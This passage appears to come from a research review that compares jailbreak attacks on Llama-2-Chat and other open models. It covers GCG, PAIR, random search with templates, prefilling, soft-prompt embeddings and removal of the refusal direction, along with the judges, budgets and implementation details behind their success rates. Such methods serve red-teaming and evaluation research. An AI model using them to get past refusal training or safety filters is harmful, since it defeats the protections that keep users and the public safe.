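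Wan and colleagues tested this by running GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests and giving the answers to eight judges from earlier papers. One researcher also labelled every answer by hand. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the human labels gave a success rate of 4.2%, and the eight judges ranged from 3.5% to 6.7%. String matching gave 6.7%. All eight judges marked 918 of the 1,040 answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B as failed attacks, which were nearly all clear failures.

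Changing the judge moved this result by about three points, which is a large relative change but far too small to turn 4% into 50%. The experiment is limited evidence, because its short search produced few successful or borderline answers for judges to disagree about.

The choice of judge matters more when an attack produces many answers that neither refuse nor comply. Xu and colleagues used both GPT-4 and string matching to score seven attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the table below, AmpleGCG is a language model trained to write suffixes like GCG's, AdvPrompter's model writes more readable suffixes, and GPTFuzz mutates human-written jailbreak templates.

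| Attack | GPT-4 | String matching |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2% | 8% |
| PAIR | 6% | 18% |
| TAP | 12% | 18% |
| AdvPrompter | 20% | 98% |
| GPTFuzz | 22% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 32% | 50% |
| AmpleGCG | 50% | 100% |

AdvPrompter looks almost perfect under string matching and fairly weak under GPT-4. GPTFuzz scores higher under GPT-4, perhaps because the list of refusal phrases used for string matching includes common expressions such as "never" and "is not", which can easily occur in a harmful answer. GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat differs by only six points between the two judges, but on Vicuna-13B it falls from 92% by string matching to 14% by GPT-4.

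The stopping rule may explain much of that fall. Xu and colleagues ended a GCG search as soon as the model's answer contained no listed refusal phrase. On Vicuna, which refuses less readily, this probably ended many searches at off-topic or vague answers, when further steps might have produced harmful ones. If so, the string-matching rule weakened the attack as well as misjudging its results.

When a judge gives a score, researchers must also choose a cutoff for success. Andriushchenko and colleagues accepted only a score of 10 out of 10 from GPT-4, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted 5 or more. One judge in Wan and colleagues' experiment rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6% across both models, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. With a second judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the success rate hardly changed with the cutoff because most scores were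 at one end or the other.

Some disagreements come from different ideas of what counts as harm rather than from errors. Llama-3-8B answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demanded their victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the story as violent, but the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Researchers rarely settle such questions explicitly. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

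### System prompt, chat template and suffix length

Xu and colleagues tested how a safety system prompt affects the success rates of AutoDAN and PAIR. They strengthened Meta's prompt by adding two sentences telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the prompt cut AutoDAN's success rate from 28% to 0% and PAIR's from 16% to 0%. On Mistral-7B, the same prompt cut AutoDAN's success rate only from 90% to 82%.

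These results may not carry over to GCG, because both attacks use readable text, whereas GCG can optimize its suffix against whatever system prompt is present. Wang and colleagues measured nearly the same rate for GCG with and without Meta's prompt, although they allowed twice as many steps when the prompt was present. Hu and colleagues also measured 53.8% with the prompt. The system prompt probably makes the search harder, but it cannot by itself explain a rate as low as 3%.

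The chat template, the fixed format that surrounds a user's message, may also affect the reported success rate. Xu and colleagues replaced Llama 2's template with plain "Human" and "Assistant" labels and left the system prompt empty. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 28% to 46%, while PAIR's fell from 16% to 12%. With 50 requests, both changes could be due to chance. On Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN's rate rose much more, from 14% to 68%. A model's refusals may depend partly on the format in which it learned to refuse.

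The effect of a system prompt also depends on what it contains. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 77% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B when the model used Meta's recommended template, including its system message. Without the system message, the rate fell to 47%, so removing a system prompt does not always make a model easier to attack.

Suffix length is another choice that success rates can hide. Xu and colleagues ran GCG with suffixes of 10 to 100 tokens, and GPT-4 judged the answers:

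| Tokens in the suffix | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 4% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 20% | 18% | 60% | 54% | 70% | 64% |

They do not say which model they attacked, so these figures show only that the length can matter a lot. The default is 20 tokens, but Yang and colleagues used 100 when they measured 50.8% for a shared suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which makes their baseline hard to compare with HarmBench's 21.2%.

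### Reimplementation

The clearest measurement on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself concerns the whitespace token that the model produces at the start of each answer, before any text. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, does not automatically add this whitespace to GCG's target string. If the researcher forgets to add it, GCG optimizes for "Sure" as the first token, where the model gives whitespace a high probability. The search must then overcome the model's tendency to begin with whitespace as well as its tendency to refuse.

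Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with and without this correction on the first 100 HarmBench requests. With the whitespace token, GCG had succeeded on 91% of requests after 250 steps, compared with 63% without it. The 28-point difference is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The corrected version also reached less than half the loss of the uncorrected one. Such mistakes are hard to notice because software usually removes the whitespace when it turns tokens back into text.

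Both of these rates use what Beyer and colleagues call "many-trial" scoring. They generated an answer at every step of the attack and counted the request as broken if any answer succeeded. Most GCG papers use "single-trial" scoring, in which researchers optimize a suffix first and test only the final one. Many-trial scoring catches suffixes that worked briefly before the search replaced them, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counted 1% of refusals as successes, and its errors were independent, 250 refusals would produce at least one false success for 92% of requests. The effect should be much smaller in practice, because successive answers are similar and errors tend to repeat. Without the matching single-trial rate, the 91% can't be compared with the 56% from Zou and colleagues.

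Other details mattered less. On Llama-3.1-8B, Beyer and colleagues tried a different version of the chat template, looser rules about which tokens the suffix could contain, and a compressed copy of the model. The rates stayed between 71% and 85% as long as the system message was present. With 100 requests, most of these differences could be due to chance.

One of these rules exists because some suffixes work as a list of tokens but cannot be typed. When a user enters the suffix as text, the tokenizer may split it into different tokens, particularly where it meets the rest of the prompt. A widely used GCG implementation misses some of these cases, so it can count attacks that no user could carry out. But in this experiment, fixing the check only changed the rate from 78% to 77%.

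Many such choices together can have a large effect. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also attacked Llama-3.1-8B with their own version of GCG, on 100 AdvBench requests. The attack worked about as well as sending the plain requests, which the model refused more than 93% of the time. They allowed twice as many steps as Beyer and colleagues, but used a suffix of only 10 tokens, ended searches that had stopped improving and tested one answer per request. They acknowledge that their version may be weaker than the original and ask readers to treat their comparisons with GCG as comparisons with that version.

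### JailbreakBench's 3%

The harder requests and stricter judge to which Chao and colleagues mainly attribute GCG's low score do not seem sufficient to explain it.

GCG succeeded on one of the 18 requests that came from AdvBench. The 95% interval runs from almost 0% to about 27%, well below the 46% to 56% that other groups found on AdvBench. These 18 requests may be harder than average, but most of the drop in success rate remains even on this older material.

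If GCG really produced harmful answers to 56% of requests, the judge would have to miss about 95% of them to report 3%. In the test against expert labels, the judge, Llama-3-70B, missed 5.5%. Lenient judges don't fully explain the earlier rates either, since Jia and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues checked answers by hand and still found 54% and 52%.

The 150-token answer length may have lowered the rate, but the random-search attack reached 90% at the same length. Other tests where GCG did well also used the safety system prompt. That leaves the possibility that GCG's search worked badly in this setup. A fault like the missing whitespace token would fit the results, because it could weaken GCG's search on Llama-2-7B-Chat without affecting its 80% on Vicuna or the random-search attack's 90% on Llama-2. But there is no direct evidence of such a fault, and even uncorrected GCG reached 63%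 in the experiment by Beyer and colleagues. The 3% is best treated as the result of one run of GCG, not as a typical rate for the attack.

### Differences between attacks under one protocol

Differences in requests, judges, system prompts and answer lengths can explain much of the variation in GCG's reported success rates, but not the gap between GCG and the adaptive attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues when both are tested under the same settings.

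On this basis, the gap was 87 points in JailbreakBench and 46 points in the repetition by Boreiko and colleagues. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate, since it does not depend on JailbreakBench's unusually low result for GCG. With 300 requests, a 46-point gap is far larger than sampling error.

Large gaps also tend to remain when the judge changes. Wan and colleagues compared GCG with an attack that removes the model's internal signal for refusal. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, that attack scored 63 to 85 points higher than GCG under all eight judges. The much smaller difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B under GCG changed direction depending on the judge. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed no clear difference.

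A comparison under a shared protocol can still be unfair, because researchers may not have implemented every attack equally well or given each one the same budget. Some of the 46-point gap could come from a weak implementation of GCG. Beyer and colleagues obtained 91%, which suggests that a careful implementation can do much better than most published baselines, but they left out the safety system prompt and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any step. To measure how much of the gap would remain, researchers would need to run checked implementations of both attacks with the system prompt and the same scoring rule.

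## Comparisons at equal cost

An attack that tests more prompts should succeed more often, so unequal budgets could explain part of the gap between GCG and the adaptive attack. On the published counts, however, the less successful attack had by far the larger budget. Chao and colleagues report these averages per request for JailbreakBench on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Tokens |
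|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0% | 88 | 29,000 |
| GCG | 3% | 256,000 | 17 million |
| Prompt with random search | 90% | 25 | 20,000 |

GCG used about 10,000 times as many queries as prompt with random search. The ratio in tokens is only about 850, because prompt with random search uses a long template that makes its queries average 800 tokens, while GCG's average 66. GCG used about 8.5 million queries per successful jailbreak, compared with 28 for prompt with random search.

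PAIR's default settings allow at most 90 queries per request, so its 0% result is weak evidence of what it could achieve with as many queries as GCG uses.

### Preparation costs

The figure of 25 queries excludes those used to develop the template and the starting suffix, as Chao and colleagues point out, whereas GCG's 256,000 queries cover its whole search.

One way to include preparation is to spread it over all the requests that benefit from it. For n requests, the amortized cost of each is

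(initial cost + n × cost per request) / n.

As an illustration with an invented initial cost, suppose that preparation takes 10,000 queries and each request then takes 25. Over 100 requests, the cost is (10,000 + 100 × 25) / 100 = 125 queries per request. It depends heavily on n:

| Requests | Amortized cost per request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,025 |
| 10 | 1,025 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 35 |

An attacker with a single request pays for all the preparation, while a benchmark with 100 requests makes the same attack look cheap.

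The number of queries used in preparation is unknown, but it would have to be about 25.6 million to match GCG's total over the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed random search up to 10,000 iterations and ten restarts, or 100,000 queries for one request, so 25.6 million queries would equal 256 searches of the maximum length. Because the template makes each query longer, about 21 such searches would match GCG's total in tokens. Finding one suffix that works on an easy request should take far fewer tokens than that.

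Query counts cannot include the human work of writing the template. Since the same template was used on several models, a comparison should count only part of that work toward the attack on Llama-2-Chat.

An attacker can also spread GCG's computation over many requests. Optimizing one suffix for 25 requests takes at most 25 × 256,000 = 6.4 million loss computations. If the attacker then uses that suffix on 100 new requests, this comes to about 64,000 per request, a quarter of what separate searches take. Zou and colleagues found that such a suffix usually works. JailbreakBench ran GCG only with separate suffixes, so it compared an attack that reuses earlier work with one that starts again for each request.

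The adaptive attack appears to take little computing time in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that 4,000 iterations on Llama-3-8B took 20.9 minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. With self-transfer, most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations, or about a minute at that speed, and fewer than 10% needed 4,000. The whole experiment took no more than a few hours.

### Restarts

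Attacks can also use a larger budget by restarting, and papers often report only the success rate after the final restart. The adaptive attack allowed up to ten restarts but reached a 100% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat with one.

The success rate of the strongest earlier attack, Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), depended heavily on the number of trials. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* that PAP succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within ten trials. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat falls to 46% with one trial.

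If every try had an independent 46% chance of success on every request, the chance that at least one of ten tries works would be

1 − (1 − 0.46)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.54¹⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

The observed rate was 92%, so all ten tries failed on about 8% of requests instead of the expected 0.2%. Either some requests are harder than others, or the tries are correlated, for example because the rewrites of a request resemble each other.

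A simple mixture fits both numbers. If PAP had a 50% chance per try on 92% of requests and no chance on the other 8%, it would succeed on 46% after one try and 91.9% after ten. Another hundred tries would then add almost nothing. Other mixtures would also fit, and under some the rate would keep rising slowly. Two points on the curve are too few to distinguish between them, so extrapolating from the 46% to more tries would be wrong.

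Two attacks with the same number of restarts can use different numbers of queries. One restart of random search can use 10,000 queries, whereas a new PAP try only needs new rewrites of the request. Comparing random search's 100% with PAP's 46% at one restart each therefore favours random search. With ten tries, PAP was only eight points behind, and it may still have sent the model fewer queries.

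### Total computation under a fluency limit

To compare such different attacks, Boreiko and colleagues counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a model once takes roughly

FLOPs = 2 × parameters × tokens,

and computing gradients costs about twice as much again. The total includes any other models that an attack uses, such as the one that rewrites prompts in PAIR. It does not depend on the hardware or on how many prompts the hardware processes at once.

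They also limited how unnatural a prompt could be, since a company can filter out gibberish before it reaches the model. Their filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The language model here is only a table of how often one token follows another in about a trillion tokens of websites, books, code and other text. For a window of eight tokens w₁ to w₈, the perplexity is

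[1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7).

If every token had a 1% chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 100. The filter rejects a prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276, a threshold chosen to let 99.9% of natural text through.

The researchers first ran five attacks without the filter, then applied it to the resulting prompts, and finally redesigned each attack to pass it. One of the five, BEAST, builds its suffix from tokens that the target model itself considers likely. On the same 300 requests as in their repetition of the adaptive attack, the success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

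| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template and random search | 82% | 0% | 63% |
| GCG | 36% | 0% | 24% |
| PAIR | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| BEAST | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Random search with a template ranked first and GCG second, both with and without the filter. The filter rejected all of the original prompts from these two attacks. Once adapted to the filter, both attacks still beat PAIR, BEAST and AutoDAN, which are designed to produce more natural text. Random search's lead over GCG shrank only from 46 points to 39.

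GCG needed a small change to test only token replacements that pass the filter. Random search accepted a change only if it improved the score and passed the filter, and drew new tokens from the 100,000 most common pairs. These changes cut the median perplexity of its suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold. The adapted suffixes contain mostly ordinary words but still do not form sentences.

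The adaptation also made the comparison of compute somewhat fairer. Random search starts from a ready-made suffix, and Boreiko and colleagues randomly changed the parts that failed the filter until the suffix passed. Random search probably lost much of its head start this way, although it kept its ready-made template. It still succeeded more than twice as often as GCG.

In a smaller test on the first 50 requests, the researchers report the median computation that random search used on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

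| Filter | Success rate | Median FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Token-pair perplexity | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Perplexity under Llama-2-7B itself | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

By the same formula, a default GCG run in JailbreakBench, at 17 million tokens, takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. This is an underestimate, because 66 tokens per query are too few to include the safety system prompt. The median random search without a filter therefore used at most about a seventh of the computation of a full GCG run.

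The attack still used far more compute than JailbreakBench's figures suggest. JailbreakBench's 20,000 tokens correspond to about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, less than a hundredth of the median in this test. The two teams used different requests and stopping rules, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but an average of 25 queries is clearly not a general measure of the effort needed to jailbreak this model.

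The attack needed four to five times as much compute when it measured perplexity with Llama-2-7B instead of the table of token pairs, but its success rate was no lower. An evaluator with a tight compute limit could mistake the need for more compute for robustness. Stricter filtering did protect the model. When the threshold let only 95% of natural text through, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate, but this filter would also block many more harmless messages.

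The attacks in this study did not all get the same amount of computation. GCG kept its default limits, while random search could take 100,000 steps and, because its prompts were longer, could use more computation than a full GCG run. PAIR stopped after three rounds in each of 20 conversations. The results are good evidence that random search beats GCG at a given amount of computation, but PAIR's 4% comes from a much shorter search.

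Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that counting FLOPs leaves out any work done in advance. A list of jailbreaks copied from a website would count as zero FLOPs, and the count for random search omits the work of preparing its template and suffix. They argue that such ready-made material has little practical value because developers will probably block it in newer models. This argument does not apply to Llama-2-Chat, since nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

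### Scores that include cost

Two studies from 2026 build cost into the reported result. Neither tested Llama-2-Chat, but their measures show what a cost-aware comparison would change.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot an attack's success rate against the average computation spent so far. They summarize the curve by the computation at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests, which is infinite if it never does. On Tulu3-8B-DPO, an openly documented chat model, they compared GCG, PAIR and a random choice among eight hand-written transformations of the request:

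| Attack | Success after 10 steps | FLOPs to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 52% | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| PAIR | 75% | 8.0 × 10¹³ |
| Hand-written transformations | 67% | 4.1 × 10¹³ |

PAIR had the highest final success rate, but the hand-written transformations reached 50% with about half the computation. Comparing success rates at a fixed number of steps would not show this difference.

The GCG searches ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates each. That makes 1,280 candidates, or 0.5% of the default, so the study measures how quickly GCG starts to work rather than the success rate it can eventually reach. The measure also omits the work of writing the transformations. On Llama-2-Chat, most fixed templates succeed on almost no requests, so they would probably never reach 50% success, however little compute each try takes.

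Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the target model instead, because every call gives a company another chance to notice the attack. Each successful request receives the score

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the maximum allowed. Failures receive 0. A success on the first call counts fully, and one that uses all the calls counts as 0.8.

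On the 7B models Vicuna, Mistral and Zephyr, GCG scored 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points below its ordinary success rates, while the scores for a version of PAP with one call per request did not change. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its success rate on every model, for example falling from 60% to 48% on Zephyr. It received this discount, the largest possible, because it always used its full budget of 20 iterations.

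The score is a poor measure of the total computation an attack uses because it compares each attack with its own limit, so 20 iterations of PAIR can lower the score more than 250 steps of GCG do. For GCG, K is the step that produced the lowest-loss suffix, even though the search continued to the end.

Such a score would barely change the comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even with the full discount, the prompt with random search attack would fall only from 90% to 72% in JailbreakBench, while GCG could score at most 3%. The reason for counting calls is also weaker for a model with public weights, because an attacker can run it privately and unmonitored.

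### Many short searches or one long one

The same number of steps can be spent in different ways. Standard GCG follows one suffix for the whole search, so an unlucky early choice can affect everything that comes later. Xiao and colleagues compared this with a staged search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, keeping the total at 500 updates:

1. They run ten separate searches of 30 updates each.
2. They select the four most promising suffixes.
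3. They continue each of these for another 50 updates.
4. They choose the final suffix from all 14 results.

The searches optimized one shared suffix on 20 HarmBench requests, and the researchers tested it on the 200 standard requests. They ranked suffixes partly by the average loss on the hardest half of the training requests, so that very good results on easy requests could not hide failures on hard ones. They also favoured suffixes that brought the loss below a fixed threshold on many requests. Success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs, were:

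| Method | GCG | I-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One long search | 43.7% | 29.8% |
| Staged, new criteria for step 2 only | 55.0% | 51.8% |
| Staged, new criteria for step 4 only | 65.2% | 57.0% |
| Staged, new criteria for both | 78.7% | 66.8% |

GCG's success rate rose 35 points without any extra updates. The best rate depended on both new selection steps, so only part of the gain comes from running more searches. A staged search that used the ordinary average loss for both selections would isolate the effect of running more searches, but the table doesn't include one.

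In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues varied the number of initial searches while keeping the total at 500 updates. Several searches generally did better than one, and ten was often best. With too many, each search may be too short to be useful. However, these results measure how well the suffixes transferred to seven other models, not their success on Llama-2-Chat.

The staged version of GCG also took 195 minutes instead of 471, even though it made the same number of updates. One possible explanation is that it ran short searches in parallel, which would reduce the waiting time without reducing the computation.

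### A comparison capped at 300 iterations

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave its own attack, DJA, and four earlier ones the same limit of 300 optimization iterations. DJA repeatedly samples answers from the target model, picks a harmful and relevant one, and optimizes the suffix towards that answer instead of a fixed opening. It also lengthens the suffix if progress stops.

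On 100 AdvBench requests, DJA had an average attack success rate of 98.8% across Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, compared with 53.2% for I-GCG and 25.5% for GCG. The comparison did not include Llama-2-Chat.

The same number of iterations also required different amounts of compute for different attacks. One iteration of standard GCG tests hundreds of candidates, while DJA follows gradients directly but has to generate and score 30 to 100 sample answers per round of up to ten iterations. On Llama-3-8B, DJA took 3.7 hours and GCG took 16.1. COLD-Attack, which uses an optimizer similar to DJA's, took 1.7 hours but succeeded on 35% of requests, compared with 100% for DJA. The limit of 300 iterations was below GCG's usual 500.

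A model listed as Llama-2-13B, presumably the chat version, appears only in a separate test with no limit on the number of rounds. DJA succeeded on every request to all 40 models in that test, so the models can be compared only by how many rounds it needed. Llama-2-13B was not robust, but it was still relatively hard to jailbreak, taking 33.9 rounds on average, more than any other model except GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-7B. Half of its requests took 13 rounds or fewer, but the hardest took 198, far beyond the 30 allowed in the capped comparison.

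### Whether more steps would close the gap

More steps alone have not been shown to close the gap between weaker and stronger attacks on Llama-2-Chat. Wang and colleagues found that GCG did no better with 1,000 steps than with 500, though only the longer run used the safety system prompt. ADC far outperformed GCG with about the same computation. When Boreiko and colleagues repeated the random search attack, it did not reach 100% success even with ten times the original step limit.

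A larger compute budget is a poor explanation for the adaptive attack's lead over GCG. In JailbreakBench, the adaptive attack would have used less computation than GCG even with a generous allowance for preparation, and in the comparison by total FLOPs it was ahead at equal compute. These results do not rule out GCG catching up with a much larger budget, because its success rate could keep rising slowly beyond the limits researchers have tried.

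## Tests without prompt search and measurements inside the model

An attack can fail because a model is safe or because a working prompt is hard to find. One way to tell these apart is to test the model without searching for a prompt. Researchers have changed how Llama-2-Chat selects words, written the start of its reply, given it inputs that can't be typed as text, and edited its internal activity. If the model then gives harmful answers, safety training has not removed its ability to produce them.

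### Changing how the model picks its words

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Top-k sampling limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling limits it to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. In 2023, Huang and others showed that changing these settings can be enough to jailbreak open models.

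Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, repeated this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using plain harmful requests and an empty system prompt. They sampled one answer to each request at each of 20 temperatures, nine values of k and 20 values of p. A safety scorer then picked the most unsafe answer to each request, and the attack counted as a success if GPT-4 gave that answer the highest harm score, 5 out of 5.

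The attack succeeded on 54.9% of the 330 requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark and 84.3% of those in MaliciousInstruct, which Huang's team had used. Without an attack, the model gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of the HEx-PHI requests.

The settings may matter less than the number of tries. If the researchers varied one setting at a time, they drew 49 answers per request. If each answer had a 1.6% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be

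1 − (1 − 0.016)⁴⁹ ≈ 55%,

which is about the observed rate. In reality some requests are harder than others, so repeated tries help less than this, and the changed settings or the missing system prompt probably had some effect. Nguyen and colleagues also found successes on half of their requests when they sampled 100 answers with ordinary randomness.

### Writing the start of the reply

In another test, Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of the reply and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. They took the tokens from harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had given to the same requests. With an empty system prompt and the same judge, the attack succeeded on 42.1% of the HEx-PHI requests with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with 40.

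Most of the effect came from the first five tokens. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of attempts did not receive the top harm score.

### Changing the input vectors

Before a model processes a token, it converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers. For *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues added vectors of their own after the request. These vectors do not have to match any real token, so the attack avoids the discrete choices that make GCG slow. Each step changes the added vectors e by

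e ← e − α × sign(∇L),

where L is the loss for an affirmative opening, as in GCG, and α is a step size of 0.001. Every number in the vectors moves by the same small amount in the direction that should lower the loss.

The researchers attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with requests from AdvBench for 200 steps and generated an answer at every tenth step. They judged answers by searching for refusal phrases, and do not report whether they used the safety system prompt. The table gives the success rate at any tested step and at the first step that triggered the affirmative opening:

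| Vectors added | Llama-2-Chat 7B, any step | Llama-2-Chat 7B, first affirmative | Vicuna 7B, any step | Vicuna 7B, first affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 53.8% | 99.4% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 58.8% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| 20 | 100% | 68.5% | 97.9% | 93.3% |

The attack needed only nine steps on average to produce an affirmative opening. Schwinn and colleagues also optimized a single vector on a quarter of the requests, and it succeeded on 89.7% of the rest.

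The 100% success rate is probably too high. An attack counted as successful if at least one answer lacked a refusal phrase, even if that answer contained nothing harmful. The model also seems to have generated its answers after the affirmative target text, which would make this partly a prefilling attack. However, a separate classifier rated the answers under attack as significantly more toxic than the model's normal ones, so some of the successes must be real.

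Llama-2-Chat was still harder to attack than Vicuna at the first affirmative opening, so its resistance to GCG is probably not due only to the difficulty of token search.

### Removing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, edited the activations, the vectors that a model computes for each token as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". They then removed this direction from every activation x:

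x′ = x − (r · x) r,

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. This works without optimizing a prompt or training on harmful answers. Adding the direction had the opposite effect and made models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

To compare the edit with other jailbreaks, they built it permanently into the weights and tested it on 159 of HarmBench's standard requests, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge:

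| Model | With the default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Of these tests, only this one covers all three model sizes. Without the system prompt, each model gave harmful answers to most requests, so the larger models were able to give such answers despite their low scores under GCG.

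With the system prompt, the edited 13B and 70B models still resisted more than 90% of the requests. The system prompt probably works partly through activity that this edit does not remove. On Qwen 7B, a chat model from Alibaba, the attack had similar success rates with and without the model's own system prompt (79.2% and 74.8%). Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the content of the prompts does not fully explain the difference between Llama-2-Chat and Qwen.

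### What these tests say about typed prompts

A person typing into a chat window cannot run these tests, because they require control over the sampling settings, the reply, the input vectors or the model's weights. Several of the highest success rates also depend on leaving out the safety system prompt. An input vector that jailbreaks the model may be far from that of any real token, so its success does not prove that a typed prompt would work.

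The tests therefore reveal a latent weakness, but their success rates do not measure the risk from typed prompts. The weakness matters in practice for Llama-2-Chat because anyone who downloads the weights has the access these methods require.

### Where jailbreak prompts lie in the model's activity

Other researchers have measured what successful prompts do inside the model. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), Lin, He and colleagues recorded the last layer's activations at the end of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with similar wording. They then reduced the activations to the two dimensions with the most variation. The harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13B-Chat.

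They then drew a line from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the harmless one and measured how far along it jailbreak prompts lay. In the 7B model, the two centres are about 90 units apart. The average remaining distance to the harmless centre was:

| Prompts | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Failed jailbreaks | 72.6 | 74.9 | 37.5 |
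| Successful jailbreaks | 45.5 | 46.1 | 28.9 |

For all three attacks, successful prompts were closer to the harmless side than failed ones, and the pattern was the same in the 13B model. Position on the line correlates with success but does not determine it, since PAIR's failed prompts were closer to the harmless centre than GCG's successful ones.

One possible reason is that PAIR rewrites the request and may soften it so much that the answer is no longer harmful. *HARC* (2026) offers a related explanation. It measured harmfulness and refusal as two separate directions and found that PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal, while DAN, a hand-written role-play prompt, suppressed only the refusal signal.

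Lin and colleagues also changed the objective of GCG's search from raising the probability of a target text to moving the prompt's representation towards the harmless side. On 520 AdvBench requests, GCG's success rate rose from 41.0% to 69.4% on the 7B model and from 26.2% to 62.3% on the 13B model, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. The modified search ran for 300 steps instead of 500.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers deliberately moved prompts in this direction and more of them worked. But a new suffix changes many things inside the model at once, and more prompts may have worked just because the new objective is easier to optimize. Arditi and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test because it edits the activations.

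### How suffixes take over the model's attention

A chat model's format puts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that GCG suffixes work mainly through these tokens. They studied 1,200 suffixes on Google's Gemma2-2B and checked some results on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test Llama-2-Chat.

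Their main evidence comes from interventions. When they blocked the formatting tokens from attending to the suffix, almost all the jailbreaks that had succeeded now failed. Many failed even when they prefilled an affirmative opening, so the suffix does more than make the model say "Sure". They also copied attention outputs at the formatting tokens from successful prompts into failed ones, and most of those then worked.

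To measure the suffix's influence, they calculated its share of the attention output at the last formatting token:

D = (a_suffix · a) / ‖a‖²,

where a is the total attention output and a_suffix is the part that comes from the suffix. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times as large a share as other kinds of added text, and the harmful request's own share fell sharply.

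Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the middle-to-late layer the researchers chose for this comparison. To test the connection, they changed the attack to reward GCG for drawing attention to the suffix. This raised the average percentage of requests that a suffix worked on from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

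For Llama-2-Chat, the evidence about attention is weaker, because the gain that Wang and colleagues got from their attention term was small and disputed.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues explain many of these results by proposing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this "shallow safety alignment". The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two factors:

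p(answer | request) = p(first token | request) × p(rest | request, first token).

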